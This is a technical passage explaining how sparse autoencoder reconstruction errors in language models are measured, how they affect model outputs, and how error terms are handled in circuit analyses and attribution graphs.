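Researchers test whether the error affects the model's output by splicing. They run the model on a text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and run the remaining layers on those reconstructions.

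### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is the increase in the model's loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Many papers convert this to "loss recovered", a scale where 100 percent is the original model's loss and 0 percent is the loss when all activations at the SAE's layer are set to zero. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, say that good SAEs generally recover 80 to 99 percent, but a model at 80 percent is only as good as a much smaller one.

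The scale makes SAEs look better than they are because zeroing a whole activation raises the loss so much. Suppose the original loss is 3 and zeroing raises it to 10. An SAE that recovers 80 percent of the difference leaves a loss of 4.4, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to about a quarter of its original value, since $e^{-1.4} \approx 0.25$.

The loss also depends only on the probability of one token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution. If $P(t)$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the probability after splicing, then

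$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and spliced models' next-token distributions is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and splicing changes these to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If the first token is the correct one, the loss is the same as before, but the KL divergence is 1.17.

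### Random errors of the same size

A large KL divergence doesn't show that there is anything special about the SAE's error, because any change of that size might do as much damage. In 2024 Wes Gurnee, who later studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line, compared the two directly. He used GPT-2 small, the widely used SAEs with 24,576 latents, and 2 million tokens of text in passages of 128 tokens. At one layer at a time, he replaced each activation either with its reconstruction or with a random vector at the same distance from it:

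$$x' = x + \lVert e \rVert\, u$$

Here $u$ is a direction drawn uniformly at random. In the residual stream, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random vectors. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. A smaller effect is expected there because those SAEs replace what a single layer adds, while a residual stream SAE replaces everything the model has computed up to that point.

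Shrinkage doesn't explain the gap. When Gurnee shortened the original activations to the length of their reconstructions without changing their direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer processes them, which removes most of the effect of a change in length.

SAE errors might also do more damage than random errors because they reinforce one another across neighbouring tokens, whereas random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token per passage. The reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of random noise on the predictions at that token and the next, with one exception at the last layer. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as typical noise of the same size, while others did far more. Tokens with an unusually large gap at one layer tended to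 have one at other layers too.

### Was the noise too weak?

Gurnee himself suggested that random vectors might be a poor comparison, because activations do not vary equally in all directions. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, of which the model uses only 500. A random vector of length 1 has on average half of its squared length in the unused dimensions, so its effective length is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. An SAE's error lies mostly in the dimensions where activations vary, so nearly all of its length is effective. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the effective length, so the SAE's error would increase it about twice as much as a random vector of the same length.

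By the same reasoning, GPT-2 small would have to use about 170 of its 768 dimensions to produce its highest ratio, 4.5, and about 350 to produce its lowest, 2.2. In reality, sensitivity probably varies gradually from direction to direction, but Gurnee's ratios are small enough for this explanation to be plausible.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed early activations in GPT-2 small and found that noise spread evenly over all directions affected the output much less than noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Engels and colleagues credit this paper and a later study with showing that Gurnee's effect disappears against a better baseline, but Heimersheim and Mendel did not test SAE errors.

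Their perturbations also had a flaw. They moved an activation $x$ towards another activation $x'$, passing through points of the form

$$(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x'$$

Moving 30 percent of the way from $x$ to $x'$ adds 30 percent of $x'$ but also removes 30 percent of $x$. Part of the effect on the output therefore comes from removing some of the original activation, which an SAE error doesn't necessarily do.

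The later study, by Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024), *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrects this by using the difference between two activations that have nothing to do with $x$:

$$x' = x + \lVert e \rVert\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}$$

If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two activations, $x_1 - x_2$, is also a sum of feature directions, some with negative strengths. Lee and Heimersheim used pairs of real activations from other texts and pairs of artificial vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

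Most of the gap closed against both baselines. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, reconstructions from several SAEs with different $L_0$ had nearly the same average KL divergence as the Gaussian baseline. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes did more damage and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that SAE errors are no longer "pathologically high" by this standard, though they could not explain the differences between layers. They also caution that averages may hide differences between individual perturbations.

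SAE errors still damage the model's output much more than evenly spread noise of the same length, so at least some of the error lies in directions the model uses. On average, the errors do about as much damage as adding unrelated content of the same size.

The Gaussian baseline also shows why this damage is only limited evidence of what the error is made of. The baseline's vectors contain no sparse features, yet they have nearly the same effect as differences between real activations. An error made of missing features could therefore be as harmful as one made of dense noise if both varied by similar amounts in the same directions.

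Comparisons at a single distance don't show how the damage would change if the error were smaller. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes cases where gradually moving the activations for one text towards those for another hardly changes the output for most of the way, then changes it suddenly. A slightly smaller error might therefore prevent most of the damage on some tokens and make no difference on others.

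### Restoring one part of the error

If the model were sensitive only to the linear error or only to the nonlinear error, researchers could ignore the other part. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding one part back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost performance returned:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathcal{L}(\hat{x} + \text{part})}{\mathcal{L}(\hat{x}) - \mathcal{L}(x)}$$

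Here $\mathcal{L}(v)$ is the language model's loss when $v$ replaces the activation. The SAEs are the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that have either about 16,000 latents or an $L_0$ near 60.

For both parts of the error, average length and the share of the missing variance supplied each predicted reasonably well how much the part would recover. The linear error may have recovered slightly more than predicted.

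"In proportion to its size" is imprecise because size can mean length or squared length, and the two can give very different predictions. If two uncorrelated parts are equally large, each accounts for half of the whole error's squared length but has 71 percent of its length. The experiment still rules out the possibility that one part has no effect. It covers only one layer, so the proportions could differ in other layers.

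If this proportionality holds as dictionaries grow, adding latents would not remove most of the remaining damage at this layer. Most of the widest SAE's error there is nonlinear error, which stays roughly constant as width increases.

### When variance is a poor guide to effect

The size of the reconstruction error is a reasonably good predictor of how much it degrades the model's output when each part of the error is spread over many directions and researchers average over many tokens. It can be a very poor predictor for a particular prompt or direction.

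Anders and Bloom spliced reconstructions into GPT-2 small while it completed 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model must predict a missing word. The original model got 26.6 percent right. Splicing barely reduced its accuracy at early layers but reduced it appreciably at late ones. They then sorted the passages by whether the model had answered correctly before and after splicing. The reconstruction error had roughly the same distribution in every group, including the passages where splicing had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

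However, the test averaged the error over each passage, which could have hidden a large error on the one token that mattered for the answer. The test therefore doesn't show that the size of the error is irrelevant at every token.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example. It compares a standard SAE for layer 10 of GPT-2 small with one trained to preserve the model's output. On a map that placed latents with similar directions close together, one region contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and only two from the other SAE. The latents in this region pointed partly away from the first principal component, which in GPT-2 is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations on first tokens.

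The output-trained SAE reconstructed this component almost perfectly on first tokens, where the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.996, but the correlation was only 0.26 on later tokens. To test whether the poor reconstruction mattered to the model's output, Braun and colleagues replaced the component's value on every later token with its value from an unrelated text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 principal components.

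The standard SAE therefore used 593 latents, almost 2 percent of its working dictionary, in a region tied to a quantity that hardly affects the output after the first token. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that, in GPT-2, the same component carries little information about the text. An SAE that ignored the component on later tokens would have a higher reconstruction error but would do almost no extra damage to the model's output.

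Conversely, low-variance parts of an activation can have large effects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that make it more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer at the current and later tokens, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. From that average they derived one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

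They then split each vector representing a whole concept, such as a sport, into two parts. One was the best approximation they could find using 16 of the word directions, and the other was the remainder. The approximation accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical concept vector.

To compare the components, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and meanwhile swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. They scaled both components to the same magnitude, so the larger one had no advantage:

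| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The component built from word directions (6–7% of variance) | 59% |
| The remainder (about 93% of variance) | 5% |

When they prevented the remainder from changing the activation along the relevant word directions at any layer, its effect fell to zero.

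This experiment doesn't involve SAE errors, and it favours the small component because the researchers chose the word directions for their effect on what the model says. The remainder also has some use, since the model could still write fluently and understand its input when they suppressed the component built from word directions. But the result shows that a small share of the variance can determine which concept a model names. An SAE that explained 93 percent of the variance in such a concept vector could in principle keep everything that lets the model name the concept, or lose almost all of it.

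### Training on the output

If researchers care about the effect on the output, they can train an SAE to minimise that effect instead of the reconstruction error. Braun and colleagues call this end-to-end training. During training they splice the SAE into the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and minimise

$$\text{KL} + \varphi \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where the first term is the divergence between the original and spliced outputs, and the second is the usual sparsity penalty for ReLU SAEs, with weight $\varphi$. Nothing in this loss requires $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$.

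The SAE might therefore preserve the output by making later layers compute it differently. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a version with a third loss term, the squared difference between the original and spliced activations at every later layer.

They compared both kinds of end-to-end SAE with standard SAEs at three layers of GPT-2 small, using an older ReLU design with 46,080 latents. At layer 6, with about 40 active latents, a standard SAE raised the loss by 0.23. An SAE trained only on the output raised it by 0.10, and one trained on the output and later activations raised it by 0.12. Over a wider range of sparsity levels, the loss increase from both kinds of end-to-end SAE was less than 45 percent of that from standard SAEs at the same $L_0$. Making the standard SAEs wider or training them for longer did not noticeably help.

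The reconstruction error went the other way. Braun and colleagues examined three SAEs for layer 6 with similar effects on the loss:

| Training target | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss | Reconstruction's length relative to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.14 | 92% |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.12 | 56% |

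The lengths are averages that exclude first tokens. A reconstruction with 31 percent of the original length would have a squared error equal to 48 percent of the original squared length even if it pointed in the right direction, since $0.69^2 \approx 0.48$. The output-trained SAE therefore has a large error by the usual measure, but it damages the model's output no more than the standard SAE does.

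Much of this error is shrinkage, which has little effect because GPT-2 rescales activations before using them. But the end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions also had considerably less accurate directions than the standard SAE's, although part of that difference may come from the standard SAE's larger number of active latents. When Braun and colleagues removed differences in length before comparing activations at later layers, the end-to-end SAEs improved greatly but still did worse than the standard SAE.

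An SAE can also have little effect on the output without capturing the model's own computation. With the SAE trained only on the output, activations at later layers were far from their original values. Separate training runs also produced quite different latents, so many dictionaries seem to preserve the output about equally well. When the loss also included later activations, those activations were about as accurate as with the standard SAE, and separate runs learned similar latents.

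Lee and Heimersheim found another sign that training on the output changes the kind of error an SAE makes. At layer 6, they moved activations along each SAE's error directions by increasing distances. For standard SAEs, the KL divergence rose much as it did for the Gaussian baseline. For both kinds of end-to-end SAE, it stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose steeply. The average distance between two real activations at this layer is about 82. End-to-end training seems to produce errors in directions where activations can move far before the model's output changes much.

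Lee and Heimersheim compared latents from the three kinds of SAE with roughly equal $L_0$. Moving an activation a fixed distance along a latent from the SAE trained only on the output changed the output less than moving it along a latent from either of the other SAEs, although one might expect training on the output to find the directions that affect it most. They suspect that output-only training preserves the output partly by using space outside the region where activations normally lie. They say this may be the opposite of what researchers want from a dictionary, but they are unsure how far it applies when the loss includes later activations.

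## Error terms in circuit analyses

Splicing tests how much the error at one layer affects the output. Circuit analysis is harder because it follows information through many layers, from prompt to answer, and every dictionary along the way leaves an error. Most methods keep these errors in the circuit as unexplained terms.

### Why the graph matches the model

Researchers often draw a circuit as a graph for one prompt. Each node is a latent on a particular token, and each edge gives the effect of one node on another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Latents for Texas become active first, followed by latents that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contains paths that lead straight from Dallas to Austin.

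The latents don't fully reproduce the activations, so the graph needs a node for each error. Adding the error to the reconstruction gives back the original activation by definition, so the model's output stays the same. If every latent and offset were zero, the error would be the whole activation, and the graph would still match the model perfectly without explaining anything.

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they add the transcoder's errors as constants. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The input to each latent is then the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a latent's input is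 6, of which 3 comes from one latent, 1 from another and 2 from an error node. A third of the input then cannot be traced further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues note that such text differs from most of the transcoder's training data. The problem extends beyond unusual prompts, though. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

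The exact match also holds only for the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. To test whether the graph describes the model's mechanism, researchers have to change something and check whether the graph predicts the result.

### Scoring an error as a single node

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a way to decide which errors belong in a circuit. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M for the output of every attention and feed-forward layer, and for the residual stream after each layer. The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

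Their method compares two texts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". It tracks a number $m$ that measures the model's choice between two answers, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To score a node, one runs the model on the first text but gives that node the value it has on the second. The change in $m$ is the node's indirect effect. A separate run for every node would take too long, so the method estimates the effect from the gradient of $m$, which measures how $m$ responds to small changes. For an error node, the simplest estimate is

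$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_e m \cdot (e_{\text{second}} - e_{\text{first}})$$

If the gradient is $(0.5, -1, 2)$ and the two errors differ by $(0.4, 0.1, 0.3)$, the score is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The circuit keeps every node whose score has an absolute value above a chosen threshold. In their experiments, Marks and colleagues used gradients at ten points between the two values, which is more accurate in early layers.

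A latent is a single number, but an error is a vector with hundreds of dimensions, and each gets only one score for its effect. Contributions from different directions in the error can cancel, so its score can be close to zero even if several of them matter. A high score doesn't show which directions are responsible.

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside it with that node's average value over the data, which is called mean ablation. They then computed

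$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the average result with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the result for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the model. On four kinds of sentence in which a verb had to agree with its subject, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance.

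This count includes error nodes, so Marks and colleagues also tested circuits without them. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing the attention and feed-forward errors did less damage. This is unsurprising, since residual stream SAEs replace much more than one layer adds. Removing the residual stream errors at every layer also forces all the information through one imperfect reconstruction after another.

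The errors alone are not enough for the model to do the task, however. When Marks and colleagues kept all of them and removed only a few nodes from the circuit, the model could no longer do it. Results like these can't be used to divide the performance between latents and errors. If the model needs both a latent and an error to produce an answer, removing either one makes it fail, so each appears to be responsible for all of the performance.

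### Repairing the damage downstream

Removing the residual stream errors does damage, possibly because the errors contain something later latents need. Researchers explored this possibility in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs and sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls".

The faithfulness score for an individual sentence becomes enormous or meaningless when the full model barely prefers the right verb, because the denominator is close to zero. A circuit with about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83 across all the sentences, but 0.53 across the third on which the model was confident. The circuit worked on about half of these confident sentences and failed almost completely on the other half.

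They then removed the residual stream errors on the last word before the verb, at every layer except the final two, and set selected latents back to their original values:

| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The most important one at layer 18 | No improvement |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The top 25 at layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| As few as the top 3 at layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

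Restoring a few latents can therefore undo all the damage from removing the errors. One explanation is that the errors contain intermediate steps in computing those latents. A model might build up a feature over several layers, a possibility known as cross-layer superposition. An SAE for a single layer might not learn the unfinished versions of the feature, so they would end up in its error.

The experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. Latents late in the model largely determine which verb it outputs, so restoring them nearly supplies the answer and might work after almost any damage to earlier layers. A useful control would be to remove equally important latents, instead of the errors, from the earlier layers and then restore the same later latents. The researchers also tried to find unfinished features with a crosscoder, but could not train one well enough.

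Removing errors from only four neighbouring layers at a time showed more clearly where they matter. Removing them from layers 14 to 17 caused the most damage, while removing them from any four layers from 18 onwards had little effect. The errors that matter for this task therefore come mostly just before the latents whose restoration helps.

Restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately would help show which one causes the damage. If restoring only the nonlinear error repaired the circuit, that error might be keeping activations within the range that later layers can handle. If restoring only the linear error did so, weak features spread over several dimensions would be a more plausible explanation. Swapping the errors between singular and plural sentences shifts the model's choice of verb, so the errors must contain some information about the sentence and can't only be keeping activations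 in range.

Another idea is that errors contain logical combinations of simpler properties, such as whether exactly one of two statements about a sentence is true. The researchers trained linear probes to detect such combinations in statements about cities. At first, probes trained on the error seemed more accurate than probes trained on the full activation, even for simple properties. With a better fitting method, all the probes improved, and those trained on the full activation were the most accurate. The early advantage probably came from poor training settings, so these tests give no good evidence that errors are rich in such combinations.

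### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a whole graph depends on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. With the shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence of each node on every other node, over paths of all lengths, is

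$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that comes from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

In a simple example, an output gets 80 percent of its input from one latent and 20 percent from an error. The latent gets 75 percent of its input from a word in the prompt and 25 percent from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. Completeness averages the non-error shares of input, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the latent, which gives (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. The replacement score is lower because it counts only paths that are free of errors all the way back to the prompt, while completeness counts all of the output's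 input from the latent, even though some of the latent's input comes from an error.

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer. Both had 10 million latents and described the same 18-layer model. The scores below are for one example prompt, and the path lengths are for another:

| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
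|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness raised to the power of path length | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last row is a rough calculation of what the replacement score would be if every step on a path had the same chance of avoiding an error. It is close to the measured scores, even though the path lengths are from a different prompt. Combining the per-layer completeness of 0.78 with the cross-layer path length of 2.3 gives 0.56. By this calculation, the difference in path length accounts for about 0.17 of the gap of 0.20, and the quality of the individual steps accounts for 0.03.

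Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can have fewer steps than the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents at layer 1. If the model strengthens this information layer by layer, the cross-layer graph has merged many small steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues also saw the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent in the per-layer graph, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. A higher replacement score can therefore come from a less accurate account of the mechanism.

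The graphs that people read are also less complete than the full ones. A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count the influence of the deleted latents as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, the graph from their default setting had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58.

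Anthropic's researchers got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts, partly because of error nodes and partly because the graphs don't explain attention patterns. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word.

Training dictionaries to match the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily help either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that replacing all the feed-forward layers at once would change the output less. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the average unexplained variance stayed at about 23 percent. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

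Skip transcoders, which have a dense linear path, did less damage to the output in Pythia-160M. In GPT-2, they had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders but no better replacement scores, possibly because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the path transmits counts as explained in the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier latents does in the replacement score.

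### What happens when the errors stay fixed

To test a circuit, researchers usually change a latent and check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts. But the graph's error nodes keep their values from the original prompt. In the real model, a change in earlier layers also changes what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If $x$ becomes $x'$, the error should become $e(x')$, but the graph still uses $e(x)$.

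Suppose an early latent has a strength of 2. In the next layer, it activates a latent with a strength of 2 and a feature missing from the dictionary with a strength of 1. A later latent adds them and gets 2 + 1 = 3. In the graph, the 1 comes from an error node. If a researcher sets the early latent to 0, both contributions disappear in the real model, and the later latent falls to 0. The graph still includes the old error, so it predicts 1 and underestimates the effect as a drop of 2 instead of 3. If the missing feature had contributed −1 instead of 1, the graph would have overestimated the effect.

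Swapping nodes between two texts, as Marks and colleagues do, causes a related problem. An activation built from the latents of one text and the error of another may be unlike any the model ever produces. If so, the error node's score partly measures the model's response to an unnatural combination.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by making the same changes in the original model and in the version with fixed errors. One layer later, the changes in the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even after adjusting for length, that leaves about 36 percent of the squared length of the change unexplained ($1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$). The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, and the largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that fixing the model's rescaling factors explains much of the disagreement about the size of the changes,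 so the fixed errors may not be the main cause.

The graphs did better at predicting which latents affect which others. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a latent's influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing it was 0.72. Part of this agreement is almost guaranteed because, with the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another follows from the same linear weights that define the edge. The comparison therefore tests the graphs only on effects that pass through further latents.

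Errors may also explain why Ameisen and colleagues often needed unusually strong interventions to change the model's answer. Setting a latent to zero was often not enough, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their latents capture the underlying mechanisms incompletely. If the latents hold only part of a concept, removing them leaves the rest in the error.

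### Replacing several layers at once

The alternative to fixed errors is to leave them out and run the model on reconstructions alone. The errors then build up from layer to layer. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation $x_1$ at an early layer and $x_2$ at a later one. The first replacement is off by $e_1$. If $J$ is the matrix that approximates how the layers in between respond to small changes, the later SAE receives

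$$x_2' \approx x_2 - J e_1$$

and after it reconstructs this input, the total error is

$$x_2 - \hat{x}_2 \approx J e_1 + e_2(x_2')$$

The first term is the earlier SAE's error after the intermediate layers have transformed it. The second is the later SAE's error, which may be larger than usual because that SAE was trained on activations from the unmodified model. The two terms can partly cancel.

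In practice, the accumulated error is large. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had chosen moderately hard prompts, which the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

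Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured how damage at different layers combines. They trained SAEs for layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, each with 65,536 latents. If $\Delta_S$ is the increase in the model's loss after replacing a set of layers $S$, their measure is

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

A positive value means that replacing the layers together does more damage than the separate replacements do in total. For ordinary SAEs, the value was strongly negative, especially when few latents were active. "Compounding" is therefore slightly misleading, because although the errors accumulate, each additional replacement adds less damage than it would alone. This may be because earlier replacements have already removed some of the same information.

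### Connecting the errors to earlier layers

Giving error nodes incoming edges could make them less mysterious. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10 percent of an SAE's error from earlier components of the model. A graph could attribute this part to the earlier latents that predict it. But at least about 90 percent of the error would remain unexplained, and a fitted linear map can connect every earlier latent to the error, which would make the graph harder to read. A correlation with earlier components also doesn't prove that the model computes the error from them.

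Poduval and colleagues use the connection between layers to change what the SAE has to learn. Much of the activation at one layer is predictable from an earlier layer, because the residual stream carries information forward. Their residualised SAEs (ReSAEs) begin with an affine map that predicts the later activation:

$$r_2 = x_2 - (A x_1 + c)$$

The later SAE learns to reconstruct only the remainder $r_2$. To rebuild the whole activation, one applies the same map to the reconstruction of $x_1$ and adds the reconstructed remainder:

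$$\hat{x}_2 = A \hat{x}_1 + c + \hat{r}_2$$

In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the activations' variance, depending on how many latents were active, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs. Yet ReSAEs did less damage to the model's predictions when each SAE received the original activation. With 320 active latents per layer, replacing all four layers raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.40. When each SAE instead received the output of earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. With at least 80 active latents, the damage from replacing several layers together was also closer to the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone for ReSAEs than for ordinary SAEs.

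However, the comparison may favour ReSAEs. If a researcher replaces every token's activation at layer 18, everything after that layer depends only on this last replacement. An ordinary SAE with 320 active latents reconstructs the whole activation from those 320, while a ReSAE also uses the latents from layers 0, 6 and 12, for a total of up to 1,280. Some of the improvement could come from this larger number rather than from better latents.

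ReSAEs also make circuits harder to read in one respect. A feature that persists from layer 6 to layer 18 may have no latent at layer 18, because the affine map already predicts it. Anyone tracing a circuit would then have to follow the feature through a series of dense matrices. The SAEs also left between 17 and 30 percent of the variance in the remainders unexplained, so ReSAEs still need error nodes for the graph to match the model exactly.

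### Circuits made of neurons

Using neurons instead of learned dictionaries is the only one of these approaches that removes the reconstruction error entirely. A feed-forward layer produces its output by multiplying its neuron values by a fixed matrix, so the neurons account for the output exactly.

Neurons at first seemed a poor unit for circuit analysis because circuits needed so many of them. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons were wrong to use the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. They instead used the neuron values before this mixing. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each of these values separately, which favors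 storing distinct information in individual neurons.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same kinds of sentences that Marks and colleagues had used. Circuits of neuron values were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents until the researchers changed how they selected nodes. Their preferred method, RelP, treats each nonlinear step as linear around the current input and calculates every node's effect in one backward pass. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the model's performance. SAE circuits with the same faithfulness were no smaller, even though they could include error nodes.

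However, neurons are often harder to interpret. When Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of the units in their circuits, SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons, though the neurons were the output coordinates that Arora and colleagues reject. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on automated interpretability measures and graph quality, even after they set weakly active neurons to zero. Neurons can still be informative in some cases. On questions that require working out a city's state and then the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the model's answer.

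Neuron circuits have no reconstruction error, but they are still incomplete. The edges between neurons rely on the linear approximation, so they hold only near the original input. The circuits of about 200 neurons cover only the feed-forward layers, while attention operates as usual. The faithfulness score measures only the model's preference between two forms of a verb, so a circuit can score close to 1 without accounting for how the model chose that verb over all the others.
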